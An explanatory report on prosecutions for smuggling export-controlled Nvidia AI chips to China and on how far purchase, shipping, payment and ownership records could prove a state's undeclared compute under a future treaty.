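# AI chip smuggling investigations and the proof of undeclared compute from procurement trails

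## What a hidden-compute case has to prove

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of export-controlled AI processors to buyers barred from receiving them, most of them in China. Since 2024, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have traced such chips through traders in Southeast Asia and through front companies, which buy in their own name for a hidden customer. Much of their evidence comes from the procurement trail, which consists of ordinary commercial records such as orders, invoices, customs forms, bank transfers and offers of resale.

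A procurement trail could also serve as evidence in a dispute between governments. Researchers have proposed agreements under which states would declare or limit their compute, meaning their capacity to run AI calculations. Under such a treaty, a government that suspected another of hiding chips would have to prove that the other state held more compute than it had declared. Purchase records are an obvious place to start, because the suspect state doesn't control a foreign supplier's copy of an invoice, but evidence sufficient to convict a smuggler may prove very little about how much compute a state holds.

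### How the chips reach a customer

An AI chip is a processor designed for the many simple calculations that training and running AI models require. The chips in the smuggling cases are nearly all Nvidia's: the A100, its faster successors the H100 and H200 (Nvidia's "Hopper" generation), and the newer B200. These chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of compute. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations it performs per second. In the study's list of alleged cases, 400 A100s come to only 126 H100-equivalents, while a batch of roughly 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, comes to about 141,000.

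Nvidia designs these chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, fabricates the H200 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Packaging and testing companies then mount the processor with its memory and check that it works. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies and other customers, directly or through distributors. Some large customers deal with Nvidia itself. The final buyer installs the machines in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and network links. At each hand-over, the seller has a commercial reason to keep records so that it can collect payment, and the buyer so that it can claim on the warranty.

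Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that anyone checking compliance with a future AI agreement should prioritise tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They note that covert data centres may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training will let many scattered sites work as one, whereas the chip supply chain is "narrow and amenable to monitoring".

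Near the top of the supply chain, one company designs most of the chips in question and one company fabricates them. Further down, there are many more sellers. By Epoch AI's account, *Wall Street Journal* reporters in 2024 counted more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips on online marketplaces. Smugglers exploit the point where the good records stop. For example, the supplier's books correctly show a sale to a firm in Malaysia, but the onward sale appears only in papers that the Malaysian firm controls. The Chinese end of the trade is a little more visible than one might expect, because selling these chips is legal in China and the sellers have to advertise.

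### What US law has allowed, and when

Whether a purchase looks suspicious depends on the rules in force on the day of shipment, and those rules have changed every year since 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which sets these rules, issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

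The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia adapted its products to each new rule. The 2022 rule covered the A100 and H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule covered those chips too, using performance density and "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. Nvidia then offered the slower H20. An investigator who finds H800s in a Chinese data centre therefore first needs their delivery date. The purchase was lawful if the chips arrived before the tighter rule took effect, but there should be a licence for any that arrived later.

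A further round of export controls in late 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. It also gave exporters eight new "red flags", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Red flags are warning signs in a transaction that a seller should look into. They matter because many of the controls depend on "knowledge", a standard that limits a firm's liability for what its customers do with the goods, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A supplier that has ignored a listed warning sign will find it harder to claim it didn't know.

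January 2025 brought two more rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) placed checks on chip fabricators and packagers, so manufacturing orders, like orders for finished chips, could now raise questions about who the customer really was. The much broader AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers and limited computing power for each company and country in the large middle tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which was never enforced. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could therefore still buy H100s without a licence, and the first step of a smuggling operation still looked the same on paper as an honest sale.

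The rules for China itself then loosened. The H20 needed a licence from April 2025, and by August the government was approving sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in exchange for a 25% payment. The implementing rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000 in total processing performance and below a set memory speed. It attached conditions:

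- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese customer must screen its own remote users, and the applicant must list those based in, or owned from, eight named places including China and Russia.
- Only exports from the United States qualify. Re-exports to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

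The government collects the 25% as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

After January 2026, an H200 in China no longer implied smuggling. But a lawful one should have a US customs entry, a tariff payment, a laboratory report and a licence behind it. An H200 that came through Malaysia will have none of these. In late February, a US enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China under the new policy (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026), and the first licensed deliveries arrived only in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). An H200 running in Shanghai that spring therefore almost certainly came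 from outside the licensing system. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November its interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that shipments had stopped.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the agency sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which means that goods go to a user or country other than the stated one. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. For these five countries, a missing licence is now a warning sign in itself, and every lawful shipment should generate either an application or a report. Traders can move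 to a sixth country, but the notice lets the Commerce Secretary add to the list.

The same rule also covers chips that never enter China. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue the service. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

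Before this rule, renting time on chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company did not in itself break the export controls. The agency had taken this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as another law firm, Wiley, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the history is not quite settled, because Morrison Foerster warn that the new notice also makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments. Anyone reading a rental contract from 2025 should be slow to treat it as evidence of wrongdoing.

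### Six links from sale to breach

All these rules bind exporters, resellers and data-centre operators. A case against a state under a compute treaty would need much more than a breach of them. It would have to establish the following:

1. The chips left the supplier.
2. They reached the state.
3. They are installed and working.
4. The state's total exceeds its declaration.
5. The state is responsible.
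6. Where the treaty limits use, someone used the chips for a forbidden purpose.

Suppliers' records are strongest as evidence that hardware departed (link 1) and weaker as evidence that it arrived (link 2). In the largest US indictment so far, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but by Epoch AI's reading, they explicitly place only $510 million worth in China.

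Even "reached the state" can be ambiguous. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for a US prosecutor those chips had already arrived, even though they had not reached the Chinese companies waiting to train models on them. The 600,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Two cases in Epoch AI's list imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100, and at that price Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would buy about 96,000 chips. The rest may come from sales in other quarters or orders not yet on Nvidia's books, or the report may overstate the stock. James writes that most of each Chinese company's licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 H200s, must stay outside the mainland.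 A treaty would include those chips in China's total if it counted by ownership but not if it counted by location.

The Hong Kong stock also shows why installation (link 3) needs separate proof, since a chip does no computing while it is in a crate. How much that matters depends on the treaty's wording. A duty to declare every chip would cover crated chips, but a limit on operating capacity would not.

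Procurement evidence is weakest on the total (link 4). Suppose a state declares one million H100-equivalents, and investigators prove that 5,000 smuggled chips are running in one of its data centres. The state can reply that the 5,000 are part of the million. Unless the declaration lists chips by site or serial number, the accuser has to reconstruct everything else the state holds, including lawful imports and domestic production, and show that the sum exceeds the declared total. This comparison is usually called a material balance. Foreign purchase records contain almost no information about domestically made chips. Estimates of the smuggled share are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

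Responsibility (link 5) has to be proved because the buyers are usually companies, and international law does not automatically treat a private firm's purchase as an act of its government. Lawyers call the legal step from the firm's act to the state's attribution. The treaty's wording could also make this link easier to prove. If a state had promised to report every AI chip on its territory, a failure to report would be the state's own conduct, whoever had bought the chips.

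A purchase record gives almost no evidence of how chips are used (link 6). An invoice for 2,000 H100s is the same whether the buyer trains a forbidden model or runs a customer-service chatbot. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat locating chips and checking what they do as separate problems. To check use, they discuss logs of chip activity, partial re-running of declared work on computers that both sides trust, and limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips. They judge checking use difficult overall, whereas inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if states let them in.

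### An export offence and a treaty breach

A smuggling conviction can succeed with almost none of this. Suppose two traders in New Jersey agree to send four servers to Shenzhen without a licence. They order the servers and give the supplier an end-user statement (a buyer's written assurance of who will use the goods and where) that names a university in Kuala Lumpur. Agents seize the servers in the traders' warehouse. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the controls, punishes a wilful conspiracy to export without a licence as well as the export itself. Messages showing that the traders made the agreement and knew it was illegal may therefore be enough to convict. Link 1 holds because the servers left the supplier, but they never reached China and nobody switched them on. The jury would have no reason to ask how many chips China owns, what it has told anyone about them, or whether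 any official knew of the order.

A state could also break a compute treaty without anyone committing an export offence. The H200s that Nvidia shipped to China under licence in 2026 were lawful exports, and chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese buyer are not exported at all, but the state would still break the treaty if it failed to report them. Conversely, a state that declared its smuggled H100s would have kept its promise to report them, even if the exporters went to prison.

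Between states, a smuggled chip is undeclared only if there is a duty to declare it, and no treaty in force imposes one. US export controls are domestic law, and China has not promised the United States that it will report what its companies buy. The present cases therefore contain no example of undeclared compute, although they involve plenty of hardware that a future declaration might have to include. Scher and Thiergart envisage verification that begins by locating the chips that exist at some starting date, through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then keeps watch over them. A chip smuggled in 2025 would belong in that initial count, and its invoice could become evidence if the state left the chip out. However, US export rules require companies to keep such records for five years, so the invoice may no longer exist by then.

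## Purchase and shipping records

A sale of AI servers usually produces at least eight documents, each written by someone who sees only part of the deal. Investigators tend to encounter them in the order below. They can get a US supplier's files fairly easily, but a freight company abroad or the hidden customer often holds the last documents.

| Document | Who writes it | What it shows if true |
|---|---|---|
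| Quotation and purchase order | Supplier and buyer | Which goods the buyer wanted, and at what price |
| End-user statement | Buyer | Who will use the goods, and where |
| Invoice | Seller | Which goods the seller billed, and to whom |
| Packing list | Whoever packs the goods | What each box contains |
| Export filing | Exporter or its freight agent | What is leaving the country, for whom, and whether it needs a licence |
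| Air waybill (by road or sea, a bill of lading) | Carrier or freight agent, from the shipper's instructions | That a carrier took the packages, and where it was to take them |
| Customs entry at the transit port | Importer or its broker | What arrived, and who took charge of it |
| Delivery receipt | Carrier, with the recipient's signature | That someone accepted the packages at an address |

Much of the public information about falsifying these records comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation by US agents and prosecutors in Houston into a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and shipped them to China and Hong Kong. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong,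 whom they accuse of running a relabelling crew, and Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT firm. The Wire China reports that both pleaded not guilty, so everything below about their conduct is an allegation.

### Orders and end-user statements

A purchase order is good evidence that someone wanted chips, but the sale may never happen. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who claimed to act for a company in Thailand, allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the charges against him and two alleged partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he transferred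 more than $20 million. The order, certificate and payment were all consistent with a sale to Thailand.

An email exchange cast doubt on the story when English asked the supplier to copy Zheng and Kelly into a discussion of its compliance review. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. The chip designer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. The purchase fell through, as did a second attempt in April 2024 to buy 500 servers in the name of another Thai company. *‘Do Not Mention China’* (Lucas, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off the authorities.

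The two orders covered 1,100 servers with controlled chips, or about 8,800 chips at the usual eight to a server. The supplier delivered none of the servers, so an analyst who estimated China's compute by adding up purchase orders would have overcounted by about 8,800 chips.

End-user statements have a different weakness, since the buyer writes them about itself. A supplier can check whether the named user exists and expects the goods, but not much more. Hsu bought from Lenovo as a straw buyer, someone who poses as the real customer. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips in his first order were for a user in the United States, and for the second he named an AI company in Thailand. The Wire China found no sign in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo called the transaction a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his paperwork. A domestic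 sale needs no export filing, so the supplier's records would stop at a company in Texas.

Hao Global's history and premises might have raised doubts. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, Hsu founded the company in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began buying millions of dollars' worth of chips even though its office suite was vacant.

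The payments also contradicted the end-user statements. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order, supposedly for the Thai AI company. Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China. Some of the money passed through several countries, and the senders included companies in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reports that individuals also sent money. Lenovo saw only the transfers from Hao Global and would have needed Hao Global's bank records to see who was funding the purchase.

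### Invoices, including those written afterwards

Since the seller writes the invoice, a false one needs either a sham seller or a buyer fronting for someone else. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement supporting the charges against Gong, describes an invoice from a sham seller. A Colorado company had billed the Hong Kong logistics company for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Agents who visited the Colorado address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and they could find no valid bank account for it.

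Another invoice, on a pallet in a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, was for 100 H200s that an Australian company was buying from a US supplier for delivery to Australia. Nothing on the invoice looked wrong, but workers in the same warehouse were covering Nvidia's name on other goods.

Some invoices were created only after investigators asked for them. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the corresponding statement in Yuan's case, agents emptied the Secaucus warehouse in May 2025, and the owners believed an undercover agent had stolen the goods. They agreed to pay him $1 million to return them and asked him for a fictitious invoice to justify the transfer. Yuan allegedly organised the inspectors who checked the boxes before payment. The next day the Commerce Department openly detained the goods, which it valued at about $30.3 million, and the group needed a lawful explanation for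 them.

According to a planning document from their group chat, which Fox quotes at length, the group had no contracts, orders or correspondence for the sale they meant to describe, and planned to fill these in after choosing a "path of transaction". One candidate for the seller was a second Colorado firm. The document's author called it a shell company that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny" and suggested building it a simple website. The other candidate was a company in Singapore, but naming it might lead investigators to its bank-transfer records. Yuan allegedly warned that the "time is wrong" on some of the papers.

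A forger can write a contract in an afternoon, but its dates must match records that other people hold. A state accused of hiding chips could produce a full set of contracts on request, so an investigator would want to know when each file was created and whether a bank or carrier has a record from the same week.

### Labels, packing lists and export filings

Anyone who inspects the boxes can expose a false packing list. The Gatekeeper network allegedly reduced that risk by relabelling the boxes to match the papers. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired workers through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". They covered Nvidia's trademark and barcodes with stickers reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not trace. The outer cartons also got new labels, with the description "Adapter Group" and invented serial numbers. The work was not very careful, since a label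 text in the chat on 8 May gave the origin as China, while the cartons that agents saw five days later were marked "Made in Taiwan".

The chat also helped agents tie the work to particular pallets. At the end of April Gong posted a corrected shipping number for a batch of 30 units. It began with "SD", as did the numbers on delivery orders that the logistics company's representative had given agents. Those orders listed the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but did not describe the contents, as such paperwork normally would. When an undercover agent asked one of the workers why he was changing the labels, the man said it was for "export purposes".

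False labels are used to support a false export declaration. The exporter or its agent must file an electronic declaration with US Customs for any export that is worth $2,500 or more or needs a licence. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company filed a series of declarations for "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board". It marked the goods as needing no licence and left the export-control classification field empty. The declarations gave the ultimate destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. That alone should have prompted questions, since goods pass through a freight facility on their way elsewhere. The declarations listed the Colorado company from the invoice as the exporter, but the contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

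### One shipment, two sets of papers

An air waybill is the carrier's record that it has accepted packages for a stated destination. The carrier can confirm the pick-up and the route, but it takes the description of the contents from the shipper. A small shipment in Fox's complaint shows how unreliable that description may be.

In May 2025 a cooperating employee of Yuan's company told agents about 85 Nvidia chips in its Virginia office. Agents followed the chips to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. According to the packing slip, the chips were going to a company in Germany. An alleged conspirator had registered that company at the German consulate in China, using his Chinese passport. The labels read "Contactor controllers", a kind of electrical switchgear.

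Agents visited the warehouse on 3 June. Three days later, the same chips had new papers for a flight to Taipei. The shipper was now a Massachusetts retailer, and a Singapore company had signed the end-user certificates. The packing list, commercial invoice and air waybill all described 85 "PCIE Modules" in 26 boxes. (PCIe is a standard connector for computer parts.) Agents opened the boxes on 10 June and found 85 A100s, worth about $663,000.

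The three papers for Taipei agreed with one another, but all were wrong about the goods. Agreement between documents is persuasive only if the people who wrote them learned the facts independently. If three clerks each look into a box and each misidentifies the contents one time in ten, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand boxes, provided their mistakes are independent. If the other two copy the first clerk's answer, all three will be wrong once in ten boxes, and the second and third answers add no evidence. Copying is routine in freight. The freight agent types the shipper's description into the waybill and the export filing, and a customs broker at the transit port may use it again, without anyone having to open the box.

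An investigator should trace each document back to the person who supplied its facts, and count all documents that rely on the same statement as one piece of evidence. This also applies to evidence that supports an accusation, since five documents that name a Chinese research institute as the recipient might all derive from one broker's email.

A shipping document that misdescribes the goods may still give the right quantity. The papers for Taipei, for example, listed the correct number of chips. Carriers count packages and charge by weight and size, so a smuggler who lies about quantity risks a dispute at the loading dock for little gain. One opened shipment is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that investigators shouldn't discard the quantities in a filing just because the description is false.

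### Ordered, exported and arrived

The Justice Department's headline figure for Gatekeeper is that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of chips. The phrase combines goods that reached China with goods that never left the supplier, and journalists have divided them differently. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses. Covering Katy News writes that law enforcement stopped $160 million worth, although it also reports that about $50 million worth got through. The published numbers measure different things:

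| What the figure counts | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Hsu agreed to buy | 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, for $160.8 million | Click2Houston |
| Chips Hao Global bought | At least $60 million | Fox, O'Neill |
| Money Hao Global paid | $53 million | Covering Katy News |
| Goods detained in Atlanta | 32 baseboards | The Wire China |
| Chips that reached China | About $50 million | Click2Houston |
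| Chips that reached China | 1,776 | Epoch AI |

Officials also credited the operation with preventing about $100 million in exports. Hao Global had paid for only about a third of its order, so most of those chips had probably never left Lenovo.

Epoch AI attributes its figure of 1,776 to Hsu's plea deal. The Wire China and Covering Katy News both draw on the court papers, but neither gives a count of the chips that arrived, so the exact figure rests on Epoch AI's reading of the deal. It is also somewhat lower than the officials' $50 million estimate implies. At about $22,900 a chip, the average price in Hsu's full order, 1,776 chips would cost $41 million, and $50 million would buy nearly 2,200. Rounding could explain the gap, or the officials may have valued the chips at a higher price. By either figure, between a quarter and a third of the 7,032 chips in the full order reached China.

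Confusion about units can distort a count even more. The Wire China reports that the Atlanta shipment consisted of 32 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, but Covering Katy News reports 32 chips. If the baseboards were full, the shipment contained 256 chips.

Any such count needs a separate column for exported chips, because goods can leave the United States without reaching China. Prosecutors sometimes make this distinction. In the case of the front company Janford Realtor, they allege that 400 A100s went to China and that agents stopped two further exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*. The published figures for Gatekeeper don't include a separate total for chips that left the country.

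### Where the trail stops

Hsu's first shipment is the best-documented journey in the case. He bought 60 baseboards for $10.8 million, inspected them in North Carolina on 12 November 2024, and then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". A courier company collected them from Lenovo's distribution centre, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. Because one company carried them all the way, its records could cover the whole journey from supplier to destination. Hsu's guilty plea supports those records. For a case against a state, the evidence establishes that the chips left the supplier and, on the US definition, reached China.

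The trail for the later shipments has more gaps. After agents stopped the Atlanta consignment in February 2025, Hsu switched to warehouses around New York. One company stored the pallets there and another exported them, mostly to Toronto. Shipping them on to Hong Kong would have required a new waybill, and possibly a new carrier and description. O'Neill and Fox cite no customs entry from Canada, Singapore or Malaysia, and no delivery receipt from a Chinese customer. They found one bill of lading from March 2025 that listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of three pallets of "adapter groups". No agent opened those pallets, but the agents believe they contained Nvidia chips because the false description matches the one on other shipments.

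In the two complaints, the evidence of what was in the boxes that left the country is mostly indirect. Agents know exactly what was in the boxes they opened, but they had stopped those boxes from leaving.

The trail usually breaks at the transit country. A US export filing covers the journey only to the destination the exporter declares, so if that destination is false, the filing contains nothing about the next leg. US prosecutors can compel an American supplier or shipping company to hand over its files, but they generally need the Malaysian authorities' help to get files from a forwarder in Malaysia. Goods that only change planes may not need a full customs entry in the transit country. Prosecutors also have little reason to pursue a delivery receipt in Shenzhen, since they can often win a conviction without one.

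The same break seems likely in the most recent of these cases. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) identifies the countries as Malaysia and Singapore. At the prices in the Hsu and Zheng cases, $300 million would buy roughly 10,000 to 13,000 chips.

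An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". If prosecutors could prove that, the case would provide evidence about the state's responsibility, which trade documents rarely do. They would need a contract, payment or delivery record that identified a Chinese state body as the customer, not just a waybill made out to a freight agent in Singapore.

The evidence against ALX Solutions, another Californian company, is harder to judge. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions links it to about 1,600 H100s. Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories* describes a search of the company's warehouse in which agents found empty trays for about a thousand chips and packing slips for an AI firm in Shenzhen. If that account is right, the trays suggest that chips had left the warehouse and the slips show where someone meant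 to send them, but neither would show that the chips arrived.

Chinese records occasionally surface too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on Chinese tax invoices. The invoices show that Sharetronic, which sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 Supermicro and Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025. They are better evidence that the servers reached China than anything in a US export filing. But the source of the servers and the exact chips inside them are unclear, so the invoices cannot be matched to a particular sale by a US supplier.

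Even a complete set of trade records would trace chips only as far as delivery. Investigators would need other evidence to show whether the chips were installed and used, and how much compute the state has in total. A serial number that appeared both in the supplier's shipping file and on a machine in China could at least link the shipment to the machine, but workers in Secaucus were told to cover the barcodes.

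## Payments, company ownership and resale records

Bank records can help investigators identify a customer whose name appears on no shipping document, because somebody still has to pay for the chips. A wire transfer record normally lists the sender and recipient, their banks, the date and the amount. US prosecutors can obtain many such records even when the sender and recipient are both abroad, because international transfers in dollars usually pass through a bank in the United States.

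### The Janford Realtor case

The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front for buying AI chips for China. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors charged its alleged owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, along with Jing Chen and Brian Raymond.

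According to the indictment summarised in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), Ho, Li and Chen found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and a second US company. Ho and others then bought the chips from several vendors, including Raymond, the sole owner of an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's processors. Two exports through Malaysia and Thailand took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s.

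The group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. A Malaysian customer would normally pay from Malaysia, so a payment from China is a reason to doubt the stated destination. It isn't proof, because a Chinese parent company might pay for servers that its Malaysian subsidiary intends to use.

### Matching payments to shipments

Investigators connect a payer with a particular shipment by comparing the dates and amounts of transfers with those on invoices and shipping papers. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wires $850,000 to a Florida firm on 3 October. Two days later, the firm pays a distributor $780,000, and the distributor invoices the firm for 100 A100s at $7,800 each. A carrier collects the boxes for Penang on 15 October.

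The payment to the distributor equals the invoice, which ties the Florida firm to those 100 chips. How strongly the records tie the Shenzhen company to the chips depends on the firm's balance before the transfer. If the balance was $12,000, the firm could not have paid the distributor without the Chinese money. If it was $5 million, the firm could have paid anyway, and the transfer might have been for something else. The remaining $70,000 looks like a commission of about 9%, and the case for this is stronger if the firm keeps the same share of later payments.

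Dates help link foreign transfers to purchases only when the transfers are rare. If a firm receives four a year at random times, the chance that at least one arrives in the week before a given purchase is about 7%. With 100 a year, the chance is about 86%, so the investigator would have to match the amounts instead. A front company with no other business is therefore easier to trace than a busy distributor. Hao Global, for example, passed on $1.5 million to Lenovo within two days of receiving it.

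The Justice Department's announcement gives only a total for the Janford transfers, but the money laundering counts, nine against Ho and seven against Raymond, may well correspond to individual payments. US law makes it a crime to send money into the country to promote smuggling, and prosecutors often charge each transfer separately.

The total is much harder to match with shipments. At $7,800 each, the value given for A100s in the Gatekeeper case, Janford's 400 A100s would have cost $3.12 million, leaving about $770,000 of the Chinese money. If each supercomputer held eight H100s and every H100 or H200 cost $25,000, the two stopped exports would have cost roughly $3.25 million more. At these prices, the transfers would have covered the chips that allegedly arrived, but not all four orders. The remaining $770,000 could be commission, freight or a deposit on the later orders.

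A payment does not identify the chips either. At these prices, $780,000 buys 100 A100s or about 31 H100s. Both purchases come to roughly 31 H100-equivalents, so the payment would still give a rough figure for compute, at about $25,000 per H100-equivalent. That rate does not hold for newer chips. The $2.5 billion of servers in the largest US indictment works out at only about $17,700 per H100-equivalent on Epoch AI's figures, because about half the chips were B200s. Epoch AI also puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price, so an investigator needs to know at which stage of the trade a buyer paid.

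Bank records contain even less information about where the chips ended up. The buyer might install, store or resell them. The money may also come from an intermediary, like the Hong Kong logistics company that funded Hao Global's deposit.

### Who controls the company

Company registers usually list directors and sometimes shareholders. But a registered shareholder may be another company, or a person holding the shares for somebody else, so investigators look for the beneficial owner, the person who really controls the firm or profits from it. They trace each corporate shareholder through its own register until they reach people. They also check whether supposedly unrelated firms share an address, a phone number or a director.

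Prosecutors say that Ho and Li owned Janford themselves, so the ownership chain was short. The US attorney, Gregory Kehoe, publicly asked what a Tampa realty company was doing sending these chips to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fox 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The company's name alone is weak evidence, because companies sometimes change their business and keep their name. The lack of any property business is stronger evidence, because it leaves the chip orders without an ordinary explanation.

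The ownership of larger buyers can be much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used corporate records to examine Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. It found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Senator Cotton's office (2025) was more definite in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, calling Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which it describes as a Chinese government-owned cloud company. Thairath reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. The ownership findings don't contradict Nvidia's statement, because a Chinese owner could leave every chip in Malaysia.

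Messages between brokers can show what people knew and intended, which registers and bank records do not. When discussing Thai orders that later fell through, Matthew Kelly allegedly wrote that a supplier needed more details about Tommy Shad English's company. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago," according to texts that The Daily Signal quotes. If the texts are genuine, they are strong evidence that the paperwork was false, because people rarely confess falsely to a business partner.

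Boasts deserve more caution. In the Janford case, Li allegedly texted that his father "had engaged in similar business on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party" (SFist 2025, citing Wired). The text is weak evidence of state involvement in this case, because it concerns the father's earlier business and a broker might say such a thing to impress a partner.

### What reporters found in China

The Janford trail runs from American suppliers towards China. Journalists have also worked from the Chinese end, where traders can sell restricted chips openly.

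In July 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors and had been in direct contact with 25 of them. Many sellers had dozens of chips a month, but Epoch AI describes the article as vague about the total. The following month, the *New York Times* reported on nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, another trader showed evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. That comes to about $50,000 a chip, or twice the usual H100 price.

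The *Financial Times* investigation of July 2025 covered larger deals, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the transactions. It reported that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, when US rules also blocked the slower H20. The B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the sales.

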